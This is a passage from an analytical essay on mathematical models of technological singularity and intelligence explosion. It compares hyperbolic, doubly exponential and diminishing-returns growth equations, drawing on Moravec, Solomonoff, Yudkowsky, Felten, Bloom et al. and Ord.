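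The hyperbola's growth rate is n/(n−t), so it has risen by only 11% by t = 1. That rise would be undetectable in the history of computing, where Nordhaus found that growth rates varied more than threefold from one decade to another.

Longer series do not settle the matter either. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analyzes six series on data storage, data transmission and calculation, three for performance and three for performance per dollar. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. The paper rejects a single exponential for all six. But a hyperbola, a doubly exponential curve and a pair of exponentials joined at a break fit about equally well, and the singularity dates implied by the hyperbolas are too uncertain to use. A single break, like the one Nordhaus found around 1944, bends a century-long trend line upward much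 as continuing acceleration would, even if the growth rate is constant before and after it.

### Faster than exponential, with no singularity

In the equation with x^p, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Other equations behave differently. Moravec also solved

dx/dt = x·(1 + log x)

where log is the natural logarithm, and found x = e^(e^t − 1). This is doubly exponential growth, which is finite at every date.

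The percentage growth rate here is 1 + log x, so each doubling of x adds the same amount to the rate, about 0.69. With p above 1, each doubling instead multiplies the rate by the same factor. The doublings still get shorter, but roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no upper limit, so x never becomes infinite in a finite time. The first ten doublings take 2.07 units of time, the first hundred 4.25 and the first thousand 6.54. Ten times as many doublings take about 2.3 more units.

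This curve still rises extremely fast. At t = 5 it is at about 10^64, while Moravec's hyperbola with n = 10 is at 1,024. The hyperbola overtakes it only when t is so close to 10 that no clock could measure the difference. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it rises over any period that people could observe.

A small change to the equation can also produce a singularity. Squaring the factor (1 + log x) changes the solution to e^(t/(1−t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

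Kurzweil preferred the version without a singularity. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, quoted in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), he said he found it hard to justify a p above 1 on theoretical grounds, but thought he could justify a term proportional to x·log x. His example was a network such as the internet, whose value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n·log n. (Under Metcalfe's law, a rival rule of thumb, it would be proportional to n².) Kurzweil also doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. He believed that historical data already showed doubly exponential growth, but the price of computation since 2001 has not borne this out.

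Kurzweil's 2001 model avoids a singularity through the debatable assumption that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially on their own. Knowledge grows in proportion to existing knowledge multiplied by those resources, so its growth is doubly exponential. Sandberg asks why the resources should be independent of knowledge, since better technology presumably makes the economy richer and lets it buy more computers. Even if resources grew only as the tenth root of knowledge, x^0.1, the equation would have p = 1.1 and therefore a singularity. Kurzweil's theoretical case against an infinity is thus weaker for this model than for the network example, where the logarithm comes from the way the network creates value.

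### A general test

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a test that covers all these cases. Write the growth equation as dx/dt = f(x), where f can be any function that remains positive as x rises. At level x, a small gain dx takes a time of dx/f(x). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level x₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity

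The growth equation dx/dt = f(x) has a singularity at a finite time t* if the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting level to infinity is finite, and no singularity if it is infinite. For f(x) = x^p and a start at x = 1, the integral equals 1/(p−1) when p is above 1 and is infinite otherwise. For f(x) = x(1 + log x) and the same start, the time needed to reach level x is log(1 + log x), which grows extremely slowly but without bound, so there is no singularity.

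The integral runs to infinity, so no measurement over a finite range can establish whether it converges. Ord gives the example of an AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but has no singularity. The first three months could still easily be mistaken for the start of a hyperbola. Forecasting a singularity requires assuming a form for f well beyond the data.

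Ord thinks doubly exponential growth is plausible when the two factors in its equation have different sources, although a small change to the equation would eliminate it. If x is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of x because they learn a little from one another, progress is proportional to x·log x. He concedes that duplicated work or a growing scarcity of good ideas could easily push growth below that. He also argues that growth without a singularity is the normal case once the equations include generation time, the time a system needs to help build its improved successor.

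The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones draw the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every date, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They place Kurzweil in the first group and Vinge in the second. Placing Vinge there is doubtful, since he had said in 1998 that his version never implied that anything becomes infinite.

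### Felten's argument

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued in 2018 that neither kind of explosion has much support. In the center's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that a literal singularity requires the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this. He added that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, and that even such growth would not be enough for a singularity.

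In a second post for CITP, Felten discussed ordinary exponential growth, which he considered the obvious alternative. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a wealth explosion. Computing power has grown far faster, and Felten estimated the increase at about ten-billion-fold over fifty years. Its effect on human life has still been gradual, because each further doubling adds only a little to things people value, such as health.

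He then suggested that machine design might be like chess. Computers' chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially. If a machine's ability to design better machines also rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then dx/dt is proportional to log x, and after a long time t intelligence grows roughly as t·log t, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten thought this plausible enough to leave the burden of proof with those who expect an explosion, though he did not claim to know that machine design works this way.

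Felten is right that exponential growth does not imply an explosion and that superexponential growth need not end in a singularity. But his claim about theory is too strong, because Aghion and colleagues showed that a singularity follows from a fairly standard growth model once machines have replaced people in all research. Ideas then raise output, output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If existing ideas also make new ones at all easier to find, the combined effect is like having p above 1. Complete automation is a demanding assumption and may be false, but the model does supply a theoretical basis for a singularity.

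The claim that faster-than-exponential growth is rare is also open to dispute. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on Felten's first post that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run of history. The dispute matters because Felten's second post treats such growth as already ruled out, though the first gave little evidence against it beyond its supposed rarity.

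In the chess example, the value of p depends on which scale the analyst uses to measure playing strength. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. Ord points out that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, with strength defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in strength, and both descriptions fit the same games.

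A singularity does not depend on that choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. It depends on how much, if at all, better machines speed up the design of their successors. We can't determine this from chess ratings alone, because they measure how well a program plays, not how much it helps build the next one. Felten's example does show that the inputs to a technology can grow rapidly while what people want from it improves slowly.

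### What an infinity in a model means

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects an actual infinity, and some economists have rejected the equations for that reason. Sandberg describes work by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who required that knowledge neither become infinite at a finite future date nor start from zero at a finite past date. The equation breaks the first condition when p is above 1 and the second when p is below 1, so only exponential growth, where p equals 1, meets both. Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Physicists still use Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, although both contain singularities. He would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present.

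Exponential models have the same limitation. A population that grows exponentially eventually runs short of food or space and levels off, but the exponential still describes the early part well. Moravec's curve with n = 10, a hyperbola, behaves similarly if we add a ceiling of one million by multiplying the right-hand side of its equation by (1 − x/1,000,000). At t = 6.8 the curve with the ceiling is at about 81,000, the original hyperbola at 89,000 and the plain exponential at 900. After that the curve with the ceiling flattens, and by t = 8.5 it has almost reached one million. The added factor, one of Benford's "resistive terms", removes the singularity but keeps almost all of the steep rise.

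Researchers disagree about whether the date of the singularity is useful as a forecast. Kendiukhov thinks it can indicate when the trend will change in an important way. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, think it is practically unrelated to any coming slowdown, because the equations leave out the shortages and other limits that would cause one. They add that the date can change greatly depending on the last data point. Their example is the hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which put the singularity on 13 November 2026. Using data up to the year 800 would have put it 300 years ahead, while using data up to 1800 would have put it only 30 years ahead.

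The population record supports Bellina and colleagues. World population has fallen short of the hyperbola since about 1970, more than half a century before the predicted date. At best, the date was an upper limit on how long the equation could hold.

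## Machine researchers as a new term in Moore's law

The modeler chooses p in the equation dx/dt = k·x^p, and can base that choice on who does the research. People designed the computers of the twentieth century, and people do not think faster when chips improve. If computers took over part of the design work, the growth rate would gain a new term that depends on how fast, or how cheap, computers already are.

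### Moravec's derivation

Moravec's 1999 note has two main quantities, computer speed V and knowledge W. It relates them by one assumption:

V = exp(W)

Each equal addition to knowledge then multiplies speed by the same factor. Moravec was thinking of innovations that work independently. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a better manufacturing process might fit twice as many gates into the same space. A computer with all three improvements would be eight times as fast.

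Suppose that a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace. Moravec scaled his units so that this pace is 1:

dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = e^t

This is ordinary Moore's law, with a doubling every 0.69 units of time. Now suppose that computers do all the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Dividing by exp(W) and integrating gives exp(−W) = −t, with the zero of time chosen to make the constant of integration zero. Therefore V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises toward zero. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 1,000 at t = −0.001, and it becomes infinite at t = 0. Because dV/dt = V·dW/dt, dV/dt equals V when people do the research and V² when computers do, so the growth exponent p goes from 1 to 2.

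Moravec considered a mixture more realistic, with people working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

The percentage growth rate of V is now 1 + V, where people contribute the 1 and computers contribute the V. The solution below is in years and assumes that, under Moore's law, speed doubles every two years when people work alone.

| Years before the singularity | Growth rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Computers' share of the research |
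|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 6 | 1.14 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 84% |

The computers' share of research doubles every two years, the old pace of Moore's law, until it reaches 100% at the singularity. For most of that time the growth rate hardly changes. Ten years before the singularity it is only 3% above its old value, too small a difference to detect in the noisy data on the price of computation. If the equations were right, somebody tracking the machines' share of research could foresee the change much earlier than somebody tracking only the speed of computers, who would notice it a few years before the singularity.

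### A machine term that grows without feedback

Growth can also speed up even if machines don't help to improve other machines. Companies might buy many more computers for research each year. Total research effort then grows faster once machines do a large enough share of it.

In a hypothetical example, human research effort starts at 100 and grows by 4% a year, while machine effort starts at 0.1 and triples every year.

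| Year | Human effort | Machine effort | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | – |
| 3 | 112.5 | 2.7 | 115.2 | 6% |
| 4 | 117.0 | 8.1 | 125.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 121.7 | 24.3 | 146.0 | 17% |
| 6 | 126.5 | 72.9 | 199.4 | 37% |
| 7 | 131.6 | 218.7 | 350.3 | 76% |
| 8 | 136.9 | 656.1 | 793.0 | 126% |
| 10 | 148.0 | 5,904.9 | 6,052.9 | 187% |

From year four to year seven, the growth rate of the total roughly doubles every year, although people and machines each grow at a constant rate. The total's growth rate is the average of 4% and 200%, weighted by the shares of people and machines at the start of the year. As the machines' share approaches 100%, growth levels off near 200% a year. On a logarithmic chart, the total follows a straight line, bends upward for several years and then follows a steeper straight line. Sandberg discusses such cases as "linear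 takeover", in which one kind of growth outpaces another without progress accelerating.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this argument to the real world. It estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that the total cognitive labor of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. When AI labor becomes comparable in size to human labor, their combined growth rate must jump. This arithmetic is sound and does not require AI to improve itself. The paper goes further and expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. That depends on AI labor continuing to grow quickly after it has caught up, and on how much progress additional research effort produces.

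### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on mechanizing inductive inference, combined falling prices and feedback in one model fourteen years before Moravec's note. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he imagined a machine with roughly the problem-solving ability of one scientist. Training the first such machine would be very expensive, but copying its memory into a second one would cost little, so a community of artificial computer scientists could grow as fast as somebody was willing to pay for hardware.

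The model has five symbols:

- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. The human community alone counts as 1 and does not grow.
- x is computing power per dollar, which is 1 at the start.
- t is the time in years.
- R is the rate of spending on machines. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.
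- A sets the pace of Moore's law.

Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Spending R dollars a year on machines, when each dollar buys x, adds R·x to the research community each year. Price-performance, x, improves at a percentage rate proportional to the community's size, c, where the human researchers alone count as 1. Solomonoff assumed that people alone double price-performance every four years, so the constant of proportionality, A, is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733 a year. When the machines match the people, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years.

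To combine the equations, differentiate dc/dt = R·x. Because dx/dt = A·c·x, this gives

d²c/dt² = R·A·c·x = A·c·dc/dt

The right-hand side is exactly the rate of change of A·c²/2. So dc/dt and A·c²/2 rise in step and differ only by a constant. At the start c = 1 and dc/dt = R, which makes the constant R − A/2, and the result is

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the community grows at a rate proportional to c², so p = 2 for c. Price-performance becomes proportional to c², and its exponent approaches 1.5. For any positive R, both become infinite at a finite date.

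Solomonoff gave times of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg's survey repeats them. Integrating 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity instead gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. The published times are about a tenth of a year too long, which does not affect the argument.

The date of the infinity depends surprisingly little on the budget. Spending a hundredth as much delays it by 17 years. When R is small, little happens until computers have become cheap, and each further tenfold cut in spending adds about 13 years, the time people alone need to make computers ten times cheaper at Solomonoff's pace.

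The middle case, R = 0.1, was Solomonoff's own forecast. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. He later thought that his price for one machine might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the infinity by 6 to 13 years at the same rate of halving, but he also thought he had overestimated the machine capacity needed to match the community by at least as much.

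The speed-up becomes visible late. The last column gives price-performance if people had carried on alone.

| Years from the start (R = 0.1) | Research effort, c | Doubling time of price-performance (years) | Price-performance, x | Price-performance without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
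| 8 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 4.0 |
| 9.84 | 10 | 0.4 | 87 | 5.5 |
| 10.5 | 23 | 0.17 | 470 | 6.2 |

After 5.3 years, almost halfway to the infinity, research effort has doubled, but price-performance is only 3.6 times its starting value, compared with 2.5 times without machines. A fall in the doubling time from four years to two would not look unusual next to the swings in Nordhaus's data. After 9.84 years, with little more than a year left, price-performance is 87 times its starting value, compared with 5.5 times without machines, and the difference would be obvious.

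Most of the early increase in research effort would happen without feedback, because computers were already getting cheaper. If the machines worked on every problem except how to make computers cheaper, price-performance would keep doubling every four years, and each year's budget would still buy more machines than the last. The community would double in size after 5.8 years instead of 5.3, and by year 9.84 it would be 3.6 times its original size instead of ten times. Feedback accounts for most of the growth only in the second half of the period, so a rapid rise in the machines' share of research does not establish that a feedback loop like Solomonoff's is operating.

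Like most people who work with such equations, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his own would break down. He thought their weakest part was the assumption that the cost of computation would fall exponentially forever. So far that fall had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. He expected several more, but his only basis for expecting any after those was "a faith based on performance of the past".

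He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. A scientific community that large, he wrote, might produce a century's inventions in one year, from relativity and the airplane to the laser and the computer. But c reaches 100 only six weeks before the equations give infinity, so this forecast depends on them holding almost until the point where he expected them to fail. A tenfold increase is a safer forecast because it comes more than a year before the equations give infinity.

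### Yudkowsky's subjective years

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, explained the idea without calculus. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers work for two years to double it. If the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, a doubling of speed lets them do two years' work in one. The first doubling after AI reaches human equivalence takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, as in any equation with p = 2, so the whole infinite series takes four years. In the version that Hanson (1996) quoted on a mailing list, computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

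In the argument, "two subjective years" means two years as the researchers experience time. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) turns the argument into an equation. Let y be the subjective time that has passed for the researchers and e^y the speed of their computers. Subjective time runs as fast as the computers do, so dy/dt = e^y. This is Moravec's equation for research done by computers alone, with y in place of W.

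Yudkowsky pointed out that we cannot determine from past data whether Moore's law is exponential in calendar time or in researchers' subjective time. As long as all researchers are people, the two pass at the same rate, so a law that is exponential in one is exponential in the other. They would diverge only if the speed at which researchers think changed.

The AI researcher Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity and adds that, if it is valid, Moore's law in a sense implies its own breakdown. The law would end in an enormous acceleration by the ordinary calendar, rather than the slowdown people usually expect. By the researchers' own clock, speed would still double every two years. Hutter asks whether anyone inside such a society could feel an explosion if everything sped up uniformly. In Yudkowsky's scenario, its citizens would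 only see the planets move more slowly across the sky.

Hutter credits the principle to Solomonoff, and Ord also presents the halving series as Solomonoff's model. But Solomonoff's mechanism differs from Yudkowsky's. Solomonoff's machines keep the speed they had when they were bought, and the community grows because new machines are cheaper. Yudkowsky's researchers all think faster with each new generation of chips. The two models also face different objections.

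In 1996 Hanson answered that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a better argument for a doubling every two subjective years. In 1998 he wrote that Yudkowsky's was the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth he had seen, but he criticized it at greater length. He argued that the pace of hardware progress over the previous half century had not risen in proportion to the number of people working on it, though he asked whether anybody had figures. He also doubted that putting lots of people to work on computers around 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers the next year would double the rate of progress.

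A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that the number of people in computing research grew by 4% a year after 1945, and that the percentage growth rate of price-performance was proportional to their number, as in Solomonoff's second equation. The doubling time would then have halved every 18 years. Starting from Nordhaus's postwar figure of a year and a half, it would have fallen to less than a month by 2025, but Epoch AI's figure for AI chips of 2023–2025 is 1.7 years. The equation therefore overstates what extra researchers achieve, presumably in part because later improvements are harder to find.

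The objection is strongest against Solomonoff, whose machines are additional researchers. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that machine capacity would contribute more than the equivalent number of people, because scientists have to communicate through the narrow channel of language, while the parts of a single large machine would have rapid and complete access to one another. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive. This conjecture is reasonable, but he offered no measurements to support it.

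Hanson's objection applies less to Yudkowsky's argument, which relies on faster researchers rather than more of them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that ten thousand people cannot do in one year what a hundred people can do in a hundred years, because some steps have to wait for others. Researchers who think a hundred times faster would also get through those steps a hundred times faster, if their experiments and factories kept pace. He assumed they would, with robots and sensors improving as quickly as the chips.

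Replying to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) called the argument an illustration of positive feedback, not a description of a plausible situation. He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as people. He thought that the argument left out the most important effect, an increase in intelligence as well as speed, and he therefore called it pessimistic. That explains why its flaws did not worry him, but the case for an actual explosion then rests on an effect that none of these equations describe.

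### Does machine research bend the curve or sustain it?

In the equations of Moravec, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, human researchers produce the exponential trend, and adding machine researchers makes growth faster than exponential. Others have argued that machines already take part in the research, and that their help explains why the trend has been exponential for so long.

Sullivan (1998), in the same mailing-list discussion, rejected Yudkowsky's premise that unaided human minds had produced Moore's law. Engineers use existing chips to lay out and simulate the next ones. He doubted they could have designed current chips within two years without the previous generation, and thought they might not have managed it at all. Computers were therefore already helping to make better computers, and this loop had produced exponential growth. He saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

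In Kurzweil's theory, feedback produces the exponential trend. In the basic version, as Sandberg summarizes it, the velocity of technology, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge, W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially at a constant rate. On this account, machines that do research would be the next in a long series of tools, each of which helped to make its successor. They would keep the trend going when people alone no longer could. Kurzweil also expected the growth rate itself to rise, but he attributed that to increasing resources.

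The two sides can both be right about their own equations because they assume different relations between knowledge and computing power. In his note, Moravec conceded that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and because searching through a growing stock of knowledge may take more computation. He then tried weaker relations and found that the singularity remains if V = exp(√W), and even if V is only W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing a constant 1, the equation in this last case is dW/dt = 1 + W², and its solution, W = tan t, becomes infinite at t = π/2, about 1.57.

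When V = W, there is no singularity. People working alone at a steady pace would raise computer speed by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate would fall toward zero. With the computers' help, dW/dt = 1 + W, and speed grows exponentially. The computers turn a falling growth rate into a steady one, as Kurzweil's theory requires. The outcome changes from exponential growth to a singularity between V = W and V = W².

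The usefulness of computers to chip designers therefore cannot settle the dispute, because designers may be unable to work without computers and still gain little from faster ones. *Sustained Strong Recursion* offers a better test by asking how much the rate of progress would respond to a sudden change in the computers. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would have risen from 18 months to 19 if Intel's engineers in 2008 had had only 1998 computers, and fallen to 17 if they had been given 2018 computers in sealed boxes, which they could use but not learn to make. He noted that if the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would multiply the growth rate by 64.

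Yudkowsky had no inside knowledge of Intel. A reader objected that simulating a modern chip on 1998 hardware would be impossible, and he replied that clusters of old machines could do it at a small extra cost for a company like Intel. Taken literally, his guess means computers about a hundred times faster would speed up progress by 6%. That corresponds to p = 1.012 and puts the singularity about 175 years away. Feedback this weak would be cancelled by any shortage of new ideas.

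How steeply computing power rises with knowledge matters much more when machines do the research. Moravec's first assumption, V = exp(W), reproduces Moore's law only if the number of researchers stays constant. If that number grew while the pace of improvement stayed roughly the same, each doubling took more work than the one before. Computing power must then rise less steeply with knowledge than exp(W), though possibly still steeply enough for a singularity.

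## What weakens the feedback from machine researchers

Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The equations of Moravec, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky leave out this increase, the time it takes to make new chips, and the computing power that researchers need for experiments. All three weaken the feedback, but by very different amounts.

### The rising cost of Moore's law

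In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, the percentage growth each produces in a year. For Moore's law, they take growth in transistors per chip to be a steady 35 log points a year, a doubling every two years. To measure research effort, they add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divide the total by the average income of men with a college degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it went on equipment and materials. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and his co-authors use patent records to estimate how much of these firms' research spending to count.

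Research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. It fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, the extra researchers would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, and transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

The exact factor depends on whose spending counts as chip research, ranging from 8 under a narrow definition to 26 under a broad one. Gaps in the early records could exaggerate the rise, so the study includes firms that are less well known today, such as Fairchild. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Even an eightfold rise supports Hanson's claim that more researchers had not brought proportionally faster progress in hardware.

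### A growth law with diminishing returns

Economists describe this pattern with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

(dx/dt)/x = δ · S^λ · x^(−β)

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of the technology x. The right-hand side has four parts besides x itself:

- S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
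- λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make progress only twice as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.2, each doubling of x lowers research productivity by 13%.

With a fixed staff, growth slows. In the long run x rises as t^(1/β), which is t⁵ if β is 0.2. If the chip industry had held its research effort at the 1971 level, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight by 2014, and transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold.

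A research staff that grows by a constant percentage n each year produces exponential growth at a rate of λ·n/β, because the extra researchers offset the growing difficulty. On this account, Moore's law held steady only because the industry kept spending more on research.

Machine researchers make the staff depend on the technology. If their number is proportional to x, so that S = c·x, the equation becomes

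dx/dt = δ · c^λ · x^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is now 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns ratio λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1, doubling research more than doubles the technology, which supplies more than enough machine researchers for the next round. If it is below 1, each round supplies too few researchers for the next, and growth slows.

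Transistor counts grew by 35 log points a year and research effort by about 6.8%, so λ/β for chips is about 5. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because economists have not agreed on its value. With λ at 1, β is 0.2 and p is 1.8.

An 18-fold rise in research effort is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks, because it makes little difference in this equation. At the pace of Moore's law, the singularity is 3.6 years away with p = 1.8, compared with 2.9 years if ideas do not get harder to find. The difference is small because research effort doubled only about four times while transistor counts doubled more than twenty times. Few technologies improve this much in response to research. For the US economy as a whole, the same study estimates β at 3.4, which implies a λ/β of about 0.3.

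The estimate for chips is based on transistor counts, but machine researchers become more numerous only if computation becomes cheaper. Computing per dollar on CPUs grew by only about 3% a year after 2015. If research effort was still growing by 6.8%, λ/β for that period would be below 0.5. For the AI chips of 2023–2025, which improved by 40 log points a year, the same calculation gives about 6.

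The estimate also assumes that machines can supply everything research needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead divides research effort into cognitive labor, C, and physical labor and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The exponent 0.7 is roughly labor's share of research spending, according to US data. If machines multiply C while P stays fixed, λ/β has to exceed 1.4 instead of 1, and the ratio for chips is still well above that. But the formula also implies that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories, which is hard to believe if C has grown a millionfold and P has not grown at all.

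### When computation buys little knowledge

So far, twice the computing power has meant twice the research. Moravec writes V for computer speed and W for knowledge. If W stands for cumulative research, the estimate for chips corresponds to V = W⁵. This is less steep than his first assumption, V = exp(W), but steeper than V = W², which he found sufficient for a singularity. Growth could still stay finite if faster computers added little to W.

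Kurzweil, like Felten, gave chess as an example of such weak returns. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions a program has to examine. In Vinge's 1998 scenario without a singularity, all software likewise improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Programmers in the scenario fail again and again to make very large systems work together.

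If research obeys such a rule, then dW/dt = log V, and the outcome depends on how much speed the new knowledge brings. With V = exp(W), log V is simply W:

dW/dt = W, so W = W₀·e^t and V = exp(W₀·e^t)

With V = exp(W), growth is doubly exponential. The computers keep speeding up progress but never cause a singularity. With V = W, the equation becomes dW/dt = log W, as in Felten's chess argument, and W grows roughly as t·log t. If V starts at about 2.7, then after three units of time it is about 500 million under V = exp(W) and about 7 under V = W.

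If V = W⁵, as for chips, then dW/dt = 5·log W. V grows roughly as the fifth power of t·log t, and its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. Diminishing returns as mild as those in chips do not prevent a singularity by themselves, and a logarithmic return to computation still allows superexponential growth if V = exp(W), but the two together make growth slower than exponential.

Research output could also grow less than proportionally with computing power, V, but faster than its logarithm. For chips, an explosion would require research output to grow faster than the fifth root of V, so it would have to more than double whenever V rose 32-fold.

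The logarithm describes a single program better than a research staff. Twice the hardware can always run two copies of a program, which can do nearly twice the work if they divide the problems between them. But many mediocre researchers may never find what one excellent researcher would. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research effort simply added up, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The return to extra hardware therefore depends on whether it yields better machine researchers as well as more of them.

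Vinge proposed a test based on how programmers build large systems. He would expect Murphy's Counterpoint to hold if they kept to deterministic engineering, and a singularity if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology. Neural networks count against the Counterpoint by this test because developers train them on data instead of writing them line by line, but the test rests only on Vinge's intuition.

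### Factories and generation time

A better chip design doesn't help research until a factory has made the chips. Hutter points out that this would hold even for a society of superintelligent programs, which could supply blueprints but would need physical machines to carry them out. Some steps are very slow. Ord describes a feedback loop lasting decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Moore's law has needed growing amounts of capital as well as labor. Machine researchers might design cheaper factories, but the savings would come only after someone had built them.

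Differential equations hide such delays because they let every improvement, however small, contribute to the next one immediately. Ord instead divides progress into rounds, each of which ends with an improved system. Round n takes a generation time Tₙ and adds a gain Δxₙ to capability. He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
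- The gains Δx₁ + Δx₂ + Δx₃ + … add up to infinity.

With a constant generation time, there is no singularity, however large the gains. When p = 2, x gains x² in each round. The differential equation dx/dt = x², starting from 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round lasts one unit, x instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows doubly exponentially but is finite after any number of rounds.

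Generation times also have to shrink fast enough. If the second generation takes 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3 as long, the fourth 1/4 as long and so on, even enormous gains per generation don't produce a singularity. If each generation takes half as long as the one before it, as in Yudkowsky's argument, a fixed gain per generation is enough.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organizes its work. But he expects those improvements to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months.

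If a generation can't be shorter than some minimum time, growth speeds up until it reaches that limit and then continues exponentially, without a singularity. Suppose each generation doubles x, the first takes two years, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. With no minimum, the singularity would come after 80 months. With a minimum of one month, x would reach 512 times its starting level after about 77 months and then double every month, a constant rate of 4,096-fold per year. With a minimum of one year, x would end up doubling every year, only twice its original pace.

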